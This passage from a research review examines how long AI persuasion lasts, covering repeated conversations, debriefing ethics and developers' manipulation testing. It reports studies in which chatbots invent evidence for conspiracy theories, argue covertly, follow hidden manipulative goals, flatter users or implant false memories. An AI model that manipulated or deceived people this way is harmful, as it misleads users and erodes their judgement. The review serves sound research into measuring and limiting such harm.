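Differences in delay explain some of the spread in results, but clearly not all of it, since the effect of debunking conspiracy theories held up better after two months than the effect on policy attitudes did after one. The best evidence on delay comes from Corbett and Tangen, who surveyed the same people twice and found that the effect shrank between 10 days and 2 months. The 10-day survey may have refreshed people's memories and slowed the decline. The two sets of policy experiments are also consistent with a gradual decline, with about 40% of the effect remaining after one month and 14% after a median of ten months, though they differed in more than their timing.

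Corrections of fact may last longer than changes in policy attitudes. Somebody who learns that brain scans show activity throughout the brain has little reason to return to the myth that we use only 10% of it, but somebody an AI has persuaded to support a tax still has to weigh it against their other priorities and could change their mind again. The studies of false beliefs do report a larger share of the initial effect remaining at follow-up than the policy studies.

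But the results for false beliefs also differ. Almost all of the effect lasted two months in the 2024 conspiracy study, while only about half lasted one month in the antisemitism study, although both had an AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. That gap in persistence is far wider than the one between antisemitic theories and British policies. Ties to identity might explain it, since people may return to a belief that their community shares. The use of different AIs or different ways of calculating the remaining effect might also explain it.

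Studies of different subjects also differ in how strongly participants held their beliefs at the start. Researchers who study false beliefs recruit believers, and Corbett and Tangen's participants started at about 91 out of 100. The policy experiments took people regardless of their views, and the ten issues in the first GPT-4o conversation had moderate public support. A strong belief could make persuasion less durable, because the person's friends, habits and favourite websites pull them back. It could also make persuasion more durable if the believer has never heard a good case against the belief before. Researchers could learn something about this from existing data by comparing the retention ratios of people who started at 60 and people who started at 95, as long as they divide the control group in the same way.

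The effect of competing messages is just as hard to separate from that of the subject. British newspapers cover policy debates every day but rarely cover how much of the brain people use, so participants in the policy experiments probably heard more opposing arguments during the delay. The two conversations in the 2025 experiment offer only a weak test of this, because neither set of issues was chosen for how often it was in the news. The retention ratio was 36% for the set of ten issues and 42% for the set of several hundred, with overlapping confidence intervals, so changing the mix of issues made little difference. A better test would rank issues by news coverage during the delay and check whether persuasion fades faster on those covered most.

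The choice of comparison can matter as much as any of these factors. In the study of psychology myths, ignoring the control group would raise the share of the effect remaining from 58% to 88%. That 30-point difference within a single dataset is larger than many of the differences between studies. It should be greatest when researchers select people for extreme ratings and then wait. Using a control group that does nothing is probably a smaller problem for estimating retention, because both the immediate and later effects are measured against the same group.

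This table sets out what else changes in the most tempting comparisons:

| Comparison | Shares remaining | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories at 2 months, policy attitudes at 1 month | About 100%, about 40% | Strength of belief, selection of participants, country, AI model |
| Conspiracy theories in general, antisemitic ones | About 100%, about 50% | Delay, AI model, ties to identity, possibly the estimator |
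| Policy attitudes at 1 month and at 5 to 10 months | About 40%, 14% | Issues, AI models, the AI's instructions, length of conversation |
| Psychology myths at 10 days and at 2 months | 84%, 58% | An extra survey in between |

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable when participants are randomly assigned to the conditions being compared. They were in the comparisons showing that GPT-4o's advantage over a written message shrank within a month and that AI was still ahead of human persuaders at the 2026 follow-up. No experiment has yet randomly assigned people to discuss either a factual claim or a policy question. Doing so with the same AI, the same kind of participants and the same delays could directly test whether corrections of fact last longer than changes in policy views. Researchers could also choose claims and policies that people hold equally strongly and that get about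 equal news coverage, which would address the two explanations that are now hardest to separate.

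## Conversations repeated over weeks

Many people talk to a chatbot every day, so the cumulative effect over months may matter more than the effect of any single conversation. A follow-up of one conversation shows how much of its effect remains when the next would take place, but not how much the next would add. By then the arguments may be familiar, and the person may trust the AI more or be tired of it.

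### How effects could add up

Suppose each weekly conversation adds *d* points to a belief, and a share *r* of the running total survives until the next one. Right after the second conversation, the effect is *d* + *rd*, the new points plus what remains of the old ones. Right after the third, it is *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d*. After *n* conversations, the sum is

$$\text{effect after } n \text{ conversations} = \frac{d\,(1-r^n)}{1-r}$$

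If *d* is 10, eight conversations produce an effect of about 20 points when *r* is 0.5 and 42 points when *r* is 0.8. The total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*), which is 20 points when *r* is 0.5 and 50 when *r* is 0.8. When only half the effect survives each week, the first four conversations produce almost 19 of the 20 points.

A constant *r* means exponential decay, and the total levels off only because every old effect eventually disappears. If 14% of each conversation's effect never faded, each conversation would add 1.4 permanent points, and a year of weekly conversations would add 73. Someone who started at 50 on a 100-point scale can't rise by 73 points, so simple addition must eventually fail.

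It could fail early. People run out of scale as they approach 100, a repeated argument may add less than a new one, and participants may get bored or irritated. The table shows the effect right after the eighth conversation under different assumptions, for a person who starts at 50 and gains 10 points from the first:

| What each later conversation does | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points | 20 | 42 |
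| Closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100 | 17 | 27 |
| Adds 30% less than the conversation before it | 3 | 11 |
| Only restores the first conversation's effect | 10 | 10 |

A follow-up of the first conversation would give the same result in every row, with an effect of 10 points immediately and 5 or 8 points a week later, depending on *r*. With fatigue and an *r* of 0.8, the effect peaks at about 17 points around the fourth conversation, then falls while the conversations continue.

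Repetition could also make *r* rise from week to week, because people remember material better when they encounter it again. Total effects could then be larger than those in the top row.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested repeated political persuasion in a field experiment close to ordinary use. Their chatbot argued about an economic policy only when the policy came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

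The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The argument depends on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) adopt in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. People have to receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments pay everyone to receive the message, so they mostly measure acceptance. In the field experiment, somebody who never mentioned the policy would have received no message about it.

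A group average can't distinguish weak arguments from rare ones. The experiment would have found the same 0.034 if only about one participant in ten had encountered a covert argument, provided that each argument worked as well as the open conversation and its effect lasted. In that case, we could learn little about accumulation from the result, because hardly anyone would have had repeated exposure. If everyone had encountered several arguments, each must have been very weak or its effect very short, which would be strong evidence against accumulation.

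The covert arguments may also have had more time to fade before the final ratings. They could come at any point in the eight weeks, while the open conversation came after a period of ordinary use, and participants may have rated the policy straight after it. In the 2025 policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect was left after a month. At that rate, an argument heard at a random moment during the eight weeks would keep about half of its effect until the end. An initial effect of 0.36 standard deviations would shrink to roughly 0.17, five times what Velez and his colleagues found. The difference in delay therefore can't explain the gap alone, but it could if only a fifth of participants heard a covert argument and each of them heard just one.

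The estimate is small but not very precise. With three equal groups and a correlation of 0.7 between the first and last ratings, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.06 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Covert persuasion could have had anywhere from no effect to a quarter of the open conversation's effect. Even a shift of 1 percentage point among all the users of a popular chatbot could decide a close referendum.

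The conclusion also applies best to subjects that seldom come up. Voters may ask a chatbot about the candidates many times in the weeks before an election, and a chatbot designed to persuade could steer conversations towards its subject instead of waiting for users to raise it. Some people also choose to argue about politics with an AI, and for them a survey experiment matches real use more closely.

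### Ratings during use and after a break

A rating on the last day of a trial measures the effect while repeated conversations with the AI are still renewing it, which is the relevant measure for a product people keep using. Researchers can measure how much of the effect remains after people stop by collecting a rating after a break.

Conversations with AI can affect people's beliefs about the items discussed differently from their ability to judge new ones, as Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) found in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. They held sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. Participants then judged the same items again, followed by new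 ones without the AI. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

Talking to the AI raised accuracy on the items under discussion by about 21 percentage points on average, and by 26 in the last session. But participants also judged new items without help at the end of each session, and on these they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. They had become worse at spotting fake news, but no worse at recognising real news.

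Participants gave the ratings at the start of each session after two weeks without the study's AI, and the accuracy of these ratings declined less. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The researchers suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the sharper decline at the end of sessions came from short-term dependence on the AI or from tiredness.

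Even that comparison is uncertain. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, but the interval around that difference runs from about −3.5 to 20.5 if their errors are independent. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without an AI, so boredom, rather than dependence, could have lowered accuracy. Tiredness could have contributed too, because the final test had six items rather than four in weeks 2 and 4. The study is reasonable evidence that three sessions did not produce a large lasting improvement, but weak evidence that the AI damaged anyone's judgement.

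#### A difference that appears early

Frequent ratings during a trial can show whether an effect is growing. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that affirms whatever its users think. Its longest experiment randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth had no conversations and answered only the first and last surveys. The conversations were about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

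People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family over the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the affirming AI than among those who used the neutral one. The affirming group also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

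The 0.37-point difference emerged early and persisted for all three weeks. If the effects of the twelve conversations had added up, the difference should have kept growing, unless most of each effect faded before the next conversation. The pattern looks more like the bottom row of the table, in which each conversation restores an effect that the first one produced. Participants' sense of being understood by the AI did build up, and it rose faster in the affirming group, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

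A repeated-use trial can therefore detect an effect without showing that it builds up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off with longer use. Their surveys ended when the conversations did, so the experiment also can't show whether people's preference for friends and family recovered afterwards.

#### A month of daily conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) started with single conversations in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*. They randomly assigned participants to spend five minutes sharing an emotional experience with either an AI or another person. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers recognised that answers given straight after a conversation might reflect how recent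 it was rather than a lasting preference.

The researchers worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, and to text or one of two kinds of voice. Participants' preferences shifted away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the shift, since everyone used ChatGPT daily. The comparison between assigned topics provides the strongest evidence, because people with a free choice decided how much to confide, and those who confided most may already have been warming to AI.

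The longer trial doesn't fully solve the problem of recency. Participants answered the last survey after 28 days of daily conversations, so many of them had probably had a conversation within the previous day or so. The trial shows that a preference shifted during a month of use. Another survey a month after the conversations stopped would have shown whether the shift lasted.

#### Reported change is not a running total

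Researchers can also ask people how much a conversation changed their mind. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, each of whom had four weekly sessions. Each participant was randomly assigned one model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large) and one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) for all four sessions. Each session had ten turns, and the researchers gave the AI hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening arguments and never let them change the subject.

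Right after each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also said how they would split a hypothetical €100 with a relevant charity. They did not rate a belief both before and after the conversation, so the reported changes can't be added up. Someone who reported a change of 30 out of 100 in all four weeks may have moved steadily in one direction, gone back and forth, or described the same change four times.

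The dataset does contain one delayed measure, a set of questions about trust in language models that participants answered before each session, a week after the previous one. The answers could show whether trust rose over the month, but not whether the conversations caused any rise, because every participant had them. Researchers would also have to allow for attrition, because the dataset includes only the 29% of 2,644 registrants who completed every session.

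### Separating accumulation, decay and changing use

A trial that measures accumulation has to vary the number of persuasive conversations while keeping everything else the same. One way is to give everyone a weekly chat with an AI for eight weeks and randomly assign which chats are persuasive. Some people get no persuasive chats, some get one in week 1, some get one in week 8, and some get eight. The remaining chats are about unrelated subjects, so every group spends the same amount of time with the AI.

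Everyone rates the belief at the start, right after the last chat, and again four weeks later, with no persuasion in between. The next table shows invented effects relative to the group with no persuasive chats. A single conversation adds 10 points, of which 80% survives each week. For people who get all eight, the table gives three possible results:

| Persuasive conversations | Right after the last chat | Four weeks later |
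|---|---|---|
| Week 1 only | 2 | 1 |
| Week 8 only | 10 | 4 |
| All eight, effects add up | 42 | 17 |
| All eight, each restores the first effect | 10 | 4 |
| All eight, repetition slows forgetting | 15 | 12 |

Comparing eight conversations with a single one in week 8 measures accumulation, because the last persuasive conversation was equally recent in both groups. Comparing a single conversation in week 1 with one in week 8 measures decay. The bottom row shows why the later rating is needed. Seven extra conversations appear to have added only 5 points at the end of the trial, but four weeks later the effect of eight is three times the effect of one, because repetition made the belief last.

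Detecting a 5-point difference between two of these groups after four weeks takes about 200 people per group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,250 per group. Studies need to recruit more people than that, because participants may drop out at each extra session. Researchers should invite people to the final survey even if they skipped sessions, and analyze them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

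Asking participants to rate their belief before and after each of the eight chats would mean 16 ratings, which could keep the belief on their minds. A random subset could answer every week to show how the belief changes over time, while everyone else answers only at the beginning and end.

#### When people choose how much to talk

A fixed schedule can't show how persuasion changes use, because the researchers decide how often people talk to the AI. Outside a trial, a person who enjoys a conversation may return. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI made people more likely to choose one next time. The *n* in the accumulation formula would then depend partly on earlier conversations.

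Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't measure the effect of repeated conversations on belief. Suppose people who already agree with a chatbot talk to it ten times a month and people who disagree talk to it twice. Heavy users will hold beliefs closer to the chatbot's even if it never persuades anyone.

Researchers can instead let a separate set of participants use the AI as much as they like, and randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral version. The difference between the two groups includes both the effect of persuasion in each conversation and the effect of any change in how often people talk to the AI. Researchers can compare this difference with the fixed-schedule results, and with logs of how many conversations each group had, to help determine which effect matters more. This design is also the closest to the field experiment on covert argument.

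In such a trial, the software should record when the topic first comes up for each person in both groups. The two versions behave identically until that moment, so the people who reach it should be similar in both groups. Comparing only those people shows how persuasive the argument is when somebody hears it, and the share who reach it shows how common exposure is. Later occasions are less useful for this comparison because the first argument may have made people more or less willing to raise the topic again.

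For the period without persuasion, switching everyone to the neutral version is better than taking the chatbot away, because removing it would disrupt habits formed over two months. Some participants will keep discussing the topic with other chatbots. Researchers can't prevent that, but they can ask about it in the final survey, after the belief questions.

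## Follow-up when the AI has argued for something false

When an experiment leaves people believing something false, researchers normally debrief them before the session ends, explaining any deception and correcting the belief. But the correction also removes the effect that a later survey is meant to measure. Researchers who have an AI talk people out of conspiracy theories don't face this conflict, and have followed participants for two months. There is much less evidence on lasting harm from AI that argues for something false.

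Read literally, the American Psychological Association's code would let researchers running a study with a one-month follow-up wait a month to debrief participants. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes the code, which asks researchers to explain deception as early as is feasible, "preferably at the conclusion of their participation", and at the latest when data collection ends. Delay is harder to reconcile with the duty not to harm participants, because someone who leaves a session believing that a vaccine is dangerous may skip a vaccination appointment before the second survey.

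Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. In their study for Google DeepMind, they gave an AI covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The 10,101 participants gave their final ratings, then watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it, all in one session. Shen and colleagues also revealed their AI's hidden instructions before participants left.

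### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The researchers allowed both to invent evidence.

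After hearing the case for a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. These are the changes in belief from baseline, in points:

| | GPT-4o without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |
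| AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| The same people after the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the correction reversed the effect. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points because it mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote.

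The final rating came right after the correction, so it shows that people easily give up a false belief while it is fresh. It can't show how long the belief would have lasted without the correction, because everyone who heard the case for a theory was also given the correction. If the effect had faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect on British policy attitudes, about 5 of the 13.6 points would have remained after a month, but a false belief could fade faster or slower. The correction may also wear off. A month later, someone may remember the AI's evidence about chemtrails and forget that a second AI refuted it.

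Among people whom the AI misled and then corrected, belief ended about 6 points below baseline, and Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below baseline, so some of the misleading conversation's influence may have remained. Alternatively, the correction may have been weaker because it targeted particular false claims rather than the whole theory. Participants had also just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, so some may have lowered their ratings because the researchers plainly expected them to.

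### False memories after a week

One early experiment measured a chatbot's misleading effect after a delay. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One group used an online form, another a scripted chatbot, and the third a GPT-4 chatbot that praised wrong answers and elaborated on them. One misleading question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A control group skipped this stage.

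Everyone then took a memory test, and all but six people took it again a week later. The researchers had described the study as research on how people react to footage of a crime, and the procedure has no debriefing between the two tests. These are the average numbers of false memories, out of a possible five:

| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
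| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 chatbot minus control | 1.28 | 0.82 |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the GPT-4 group had as many false memories after a week as on the first day, and suggest that chatbot-induced memories may be unusually stable. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled over the same week, so the difference between the groups shrank by about a third (a retention ratio of 0.64). The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3 for the difference after a week, so the effect may not have shrunk at all, or it may have shrunk by more than two thirds.

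The first test may have caused the control group's rise. One question was whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and someone who correctly answered no could half-remember a tattoo a week later. If so, the follow-up understates how much of the chatbot's effect lasted, because the control group had also picked up some false details. A group that took only the later test would have shown whether this happened.

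The setting also limits how far the result generalizes to other beliefs. Participants had no stake in how the robbers arrived, and nobody contradicted the chatbot during the week. News reports, friends and people's existing beliefs would contradict a false claim about a vaccine or an election.

### How well debriefing works

Researchers can only justify misleading people for a study if they can undo the damage afterwards. Psychologists have doubted whether they can since *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which reported two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them at random that they had done well or badly. Even after learning that the feedback had been random, participants kept judging their ability by it. A fuller debriefing,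 which also explained how such impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited, generally removed the effect.

Political misinformation can be just as persistent. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and debriefed them either before or after the questions. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people not yet debriefed than among those who had seen unrelated material, and still 8.4 points higher after a standard debriefing. The debriefing may have done some good, but the difference between those figures was not statistically significant. Standard debriefings worked more reliably on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

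Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger debriefing, in which participants read a detailed fact-check and had to tick a box confirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, it made beliefs more accurate by over 2 points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. The researchers leave open whether the change was sincere or would last, since participants answered just after ticking the box.

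Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them two of four invented news stories about COVID-19 and explaining in a debriefing that both were false. Participants had first rated the stories' truthfulness at 28.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later they rated the same stories 18.9 and the two invented stories they hadn't seen before 22.1. They were still more likely to report remembering a story as a real event if they had seen it the week before. For a story about a vaccine cover-up, 7.1% of people who had seen it did so, compared with 2.1% of people who had not.

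The debriefing therefore seems to have worked better on belief than on memory. But this analysis includes only 37% of the people who completed the original study, and anyone who resented being fooled may not have left an email address. The unseen stories are also an imperfect comparison, because the debriefing probably made people more suspicious of all the stories in the second survey.

*Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem by recruiting new people for comparison. Six months after a debriefing about invented stories from Ireland's abortion referendum, 14% of the original participants falsely remembered a story they had seen, down from 24% at first. Among the new recruits, 21% falsely remembered it. The two groups were similar in age and interest in the referendum, but people were not randomly assigned to them.

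Even a false childhood memory can usually be corrected. In *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), interviewers convinced 52% of 123 participants that they had once been lost in a shopping centre. Right after being debriefed, 6.8% still believed it, and three days later 8% did. However, Greene and colleagues also describe an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered an invented childhood event after a year, despite a full debriefing.

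### Designs that allow a delayed measurement

Researchers can avoid the question of truth by choosing policies on which reasonable people disagree. For example, they can randomly assign the AI to argue for a congestion charge with half the participants and against it with the other half. Nobody leaves with a belief that needs correcting, so researchers can follow up a month later, as in the 2025 experiments on British policies, or five to ten months later, as in the 2026 ones. If the AI is equally persuasive in both directions, average opinion in the whole sample should barely move, and the gap between the two halves is twice the effect in one direction. Detecting that gap takes about a quarter as many people per group as comparing one half with a control group.

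A change of opinion about a congestion charge isn't a false belief, so it may not show how long false beliefs last. Costello and colleagues found that false and accurate cases were about equally persuasive at first, but the effects of the false ones could fade faster once people come across the facts. The AI may also invent evidence for a reasonable position, and researchers would have to correct that evidence. If the AI hides its aim, as it did in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, they must still explain the deception. An openly persuasive AI avoids this, but the results may not apply to covert manipulation.

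Studies that use harmless falsehoods come closer to the real problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for wrong answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. When participants received no feedback, an AI that was wrong every time persuaded them in 48% of conversations. Researchers can also invent the subject matter. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) used a made-up study and two made-up case histories to suggest that firefighters who take risks do better at their jobs.

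If such a belief lasts for a month, it does little harm, and standard debriefings seem to work well on this kind of material. Questions with a right answer also let researchers test directly whether people stay persuaded longer when the AI argued for the truth. The AI argues for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others, and the follow-up compares how much of each effect remains. But most people don't care how a canoe floats. They have no reason to defend a wrong answer and no community that shares it, so the result may not generalize well to conspiracy theories.

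#### Consent to a delayed debriefing

The most direct way to measure how long a false belief lasts is to postpone the correction, with participants' agreement. Before the conversation, the consent form says that some of what the AI tells them may be false, that they will learn which parts after a second survey three days later, and that they can leave and get the full explanation at any time. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* objects that people can't consent to a deception after it has happened. Advance consent partly answers this objection, although participants still don't know which falsehood they are agreeing to hear.

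A general warning does not necessarily ruin the experiment. Jones and colleagues told participants on the consent form that the study involved deception and that a full debriefing would follow, and Costello and colleagues told theirs that some information might be inaccurate. The AI was still persuasive in both studies. But knowing that they will be told the truth on a particular day could make people hold off from forming an opinion or look the subject up, and ordinary users get no such notice.

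A short delay limits the harm but also limits what researchers can learn. In the decay curves calculated earlier from a one-month result of 40%, between 69% and 91% of an effect remains on day 3, whether or not any of it lasts for years. After a long delay, however, corrections tend to work less well. Researchers also can't rely on the second survey to deliver the correction, because some people won't open it. They should send the full explanation to everyone on the promised day, including people who quit during the conversation, and confirm that it arrived.

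For claims that could affect someone's health or vote, even a three-day delay before debriefing is hard to defend. The remaining option is to debrief everyone immediately and contact them again later to check for leftover belief. The follow-up can run for as long as researchers like, and it would reveal a sleeper effect or the continued influence of corrected information. However, it measures how well the correction lasts. If no false belief remains after a month, that is good for the participants but doesn't show what happens to users whom nobody corrects. The study also needs a randomly assigned group that never heard the false claim, which Costello and colleagues did not have.

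When the falsehood is harmless, researchers can randomise when they debrief participants. One group has an unrelated chat, and two groups hear the AI argue for a wrong answer. Researchers tell one of these two groups the truth immediately and the other after a month, once everyone has rated the answer again. Suppose average belief in the wrong answer at one month is 30 in the unrelated-chat group, 33 in the group debriefed immediately and 42 in the group not yet debriefed. The AI's argument has then raised belief by 12 points without a debriefing and by 3 points despite an immediate one. Another survey a month after the later debriefing would show whether correcting people late works as well as correcting them immediately.

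## Fitting delayed measurement into testing before release

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and some now test persuasion too. Most of these persuasion tests end when the conversation does, so they can't show how much of an effect lasts.

### What developers and public bodies test

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory. The definition does not require the changes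 to outlast the interactions. But Google recommends only moderate security for such models partly because it expects this kind of harm to develop relatively slowly, and slow harm depends heavily on how long changed beliefs last.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants chatted with the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards they rated their beliefs again and could back them with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The model was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health. Telling it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy conversations, but usually did not make it more persuasive. Developers therefore can't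 replace experiments on people with a count of manipulative tactics in transcripts.

Google DeepMind's (2026) published procedure for these experiments ends with a debriefing and has no later survey. Adding one would also require a different control group, because the current one reads cards that are themselves persuasive. The experiments therefore measure the AI's advantage over reading, and that advantage nearly vanished within a month in the 2025 experiments on British policies. A delayed version of Google's test could find no difference between the groups even if the AI had a lasting effect. Google has continued to test for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the threshold and independent external testing.

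For the system card of GPT-4o (2024), the document it published about the model's safety, OpenAI tested how far the model's voice conversations and audio clips changed political opinions. It surveyed participants again a week later, before debriefing them, and found effects close to zero. But in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, none of which requires a follow-up.

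Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024) had people rate a claim, read an argument written by a person or a Claude model, and rate the claim again immediately afterward. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 4.5 models (2025) concentrate on the model's own conduct, such as whether it flatters or deceives users in test conversations. Some outside tests also examine conduct, including *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which reports how often models try to persuade someone of conspiracy theories or harmful ideas. Tests of conduct can show that a model refuses to manipulate people, but they don't measure anyone's beliefs, either immediately or later.

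The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. But the code largely lets companies choose their own tests and does not require them to measure outcomes after a delay.

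The UK government's AI Security Institute has done the most to measure delayed outcomes. Its researchers helped run the British policy experiments, which had follow-ups after one month and after five to ten months but tested models that were already public. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen (2025) described randomised trials as the gold standard, because influence depends on who the user is, how long they talk to the AI and in what setting. She said that most evaluations instead check whether a model refuses to influence people or have it talk to simulated users, since both are easy to repeat.

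### What an immediate comparison shows

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the largest recent comparison of models, has no delayed outcome. It tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, the AI argued against each participant's existing view, while a placebo group saw unrelated or blank material. Right afterwards, everyone rated the policy on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to support or no support.

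The table gives the second experiment's results as percentage-point effects, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is a calculation from the minimum wage results. It shows how much of its effect each model would have to retain to match Claude Sonnet 4.5, if Claude retained 30%:

| Model | Both topics | Minimum wage | Retention needed to match Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 16.7 (1.4) | 30% |
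| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 14.5 (1.4) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 13.6 (1.4) | 37% |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 10.7 (1.4) | 47% |

The order is the same on both topics, which suggests that the ranking isn't specific to one policy. On the minimum wage, the gap between Claude and Grok is also too large to attribute to chance, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are too close to rank.

The order could be different a month later. GPT-5 would overtake Claude if it retained slightly more of its effect than Claude did, and even Grok would catch up if it retained 47% and Claude retained 30%. Differences of that size are plausible, since the 2025 British estimates for a conversation and a written message were almost as far apart, although their confidence intervals were wide.

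The models also seem to persuade in different ways. When simply told to persuade, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition, and its effect was 20.4 points. When the researchers told the models to rely on information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 points and Claude's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. If the effects of facts and calls to action last for different lengths of time, the models' effects will too.

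Chen and colleagues also measured effects right afterwards when they compared the chatbots with human campaigning. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for lower college fees by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. They conclude that the models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

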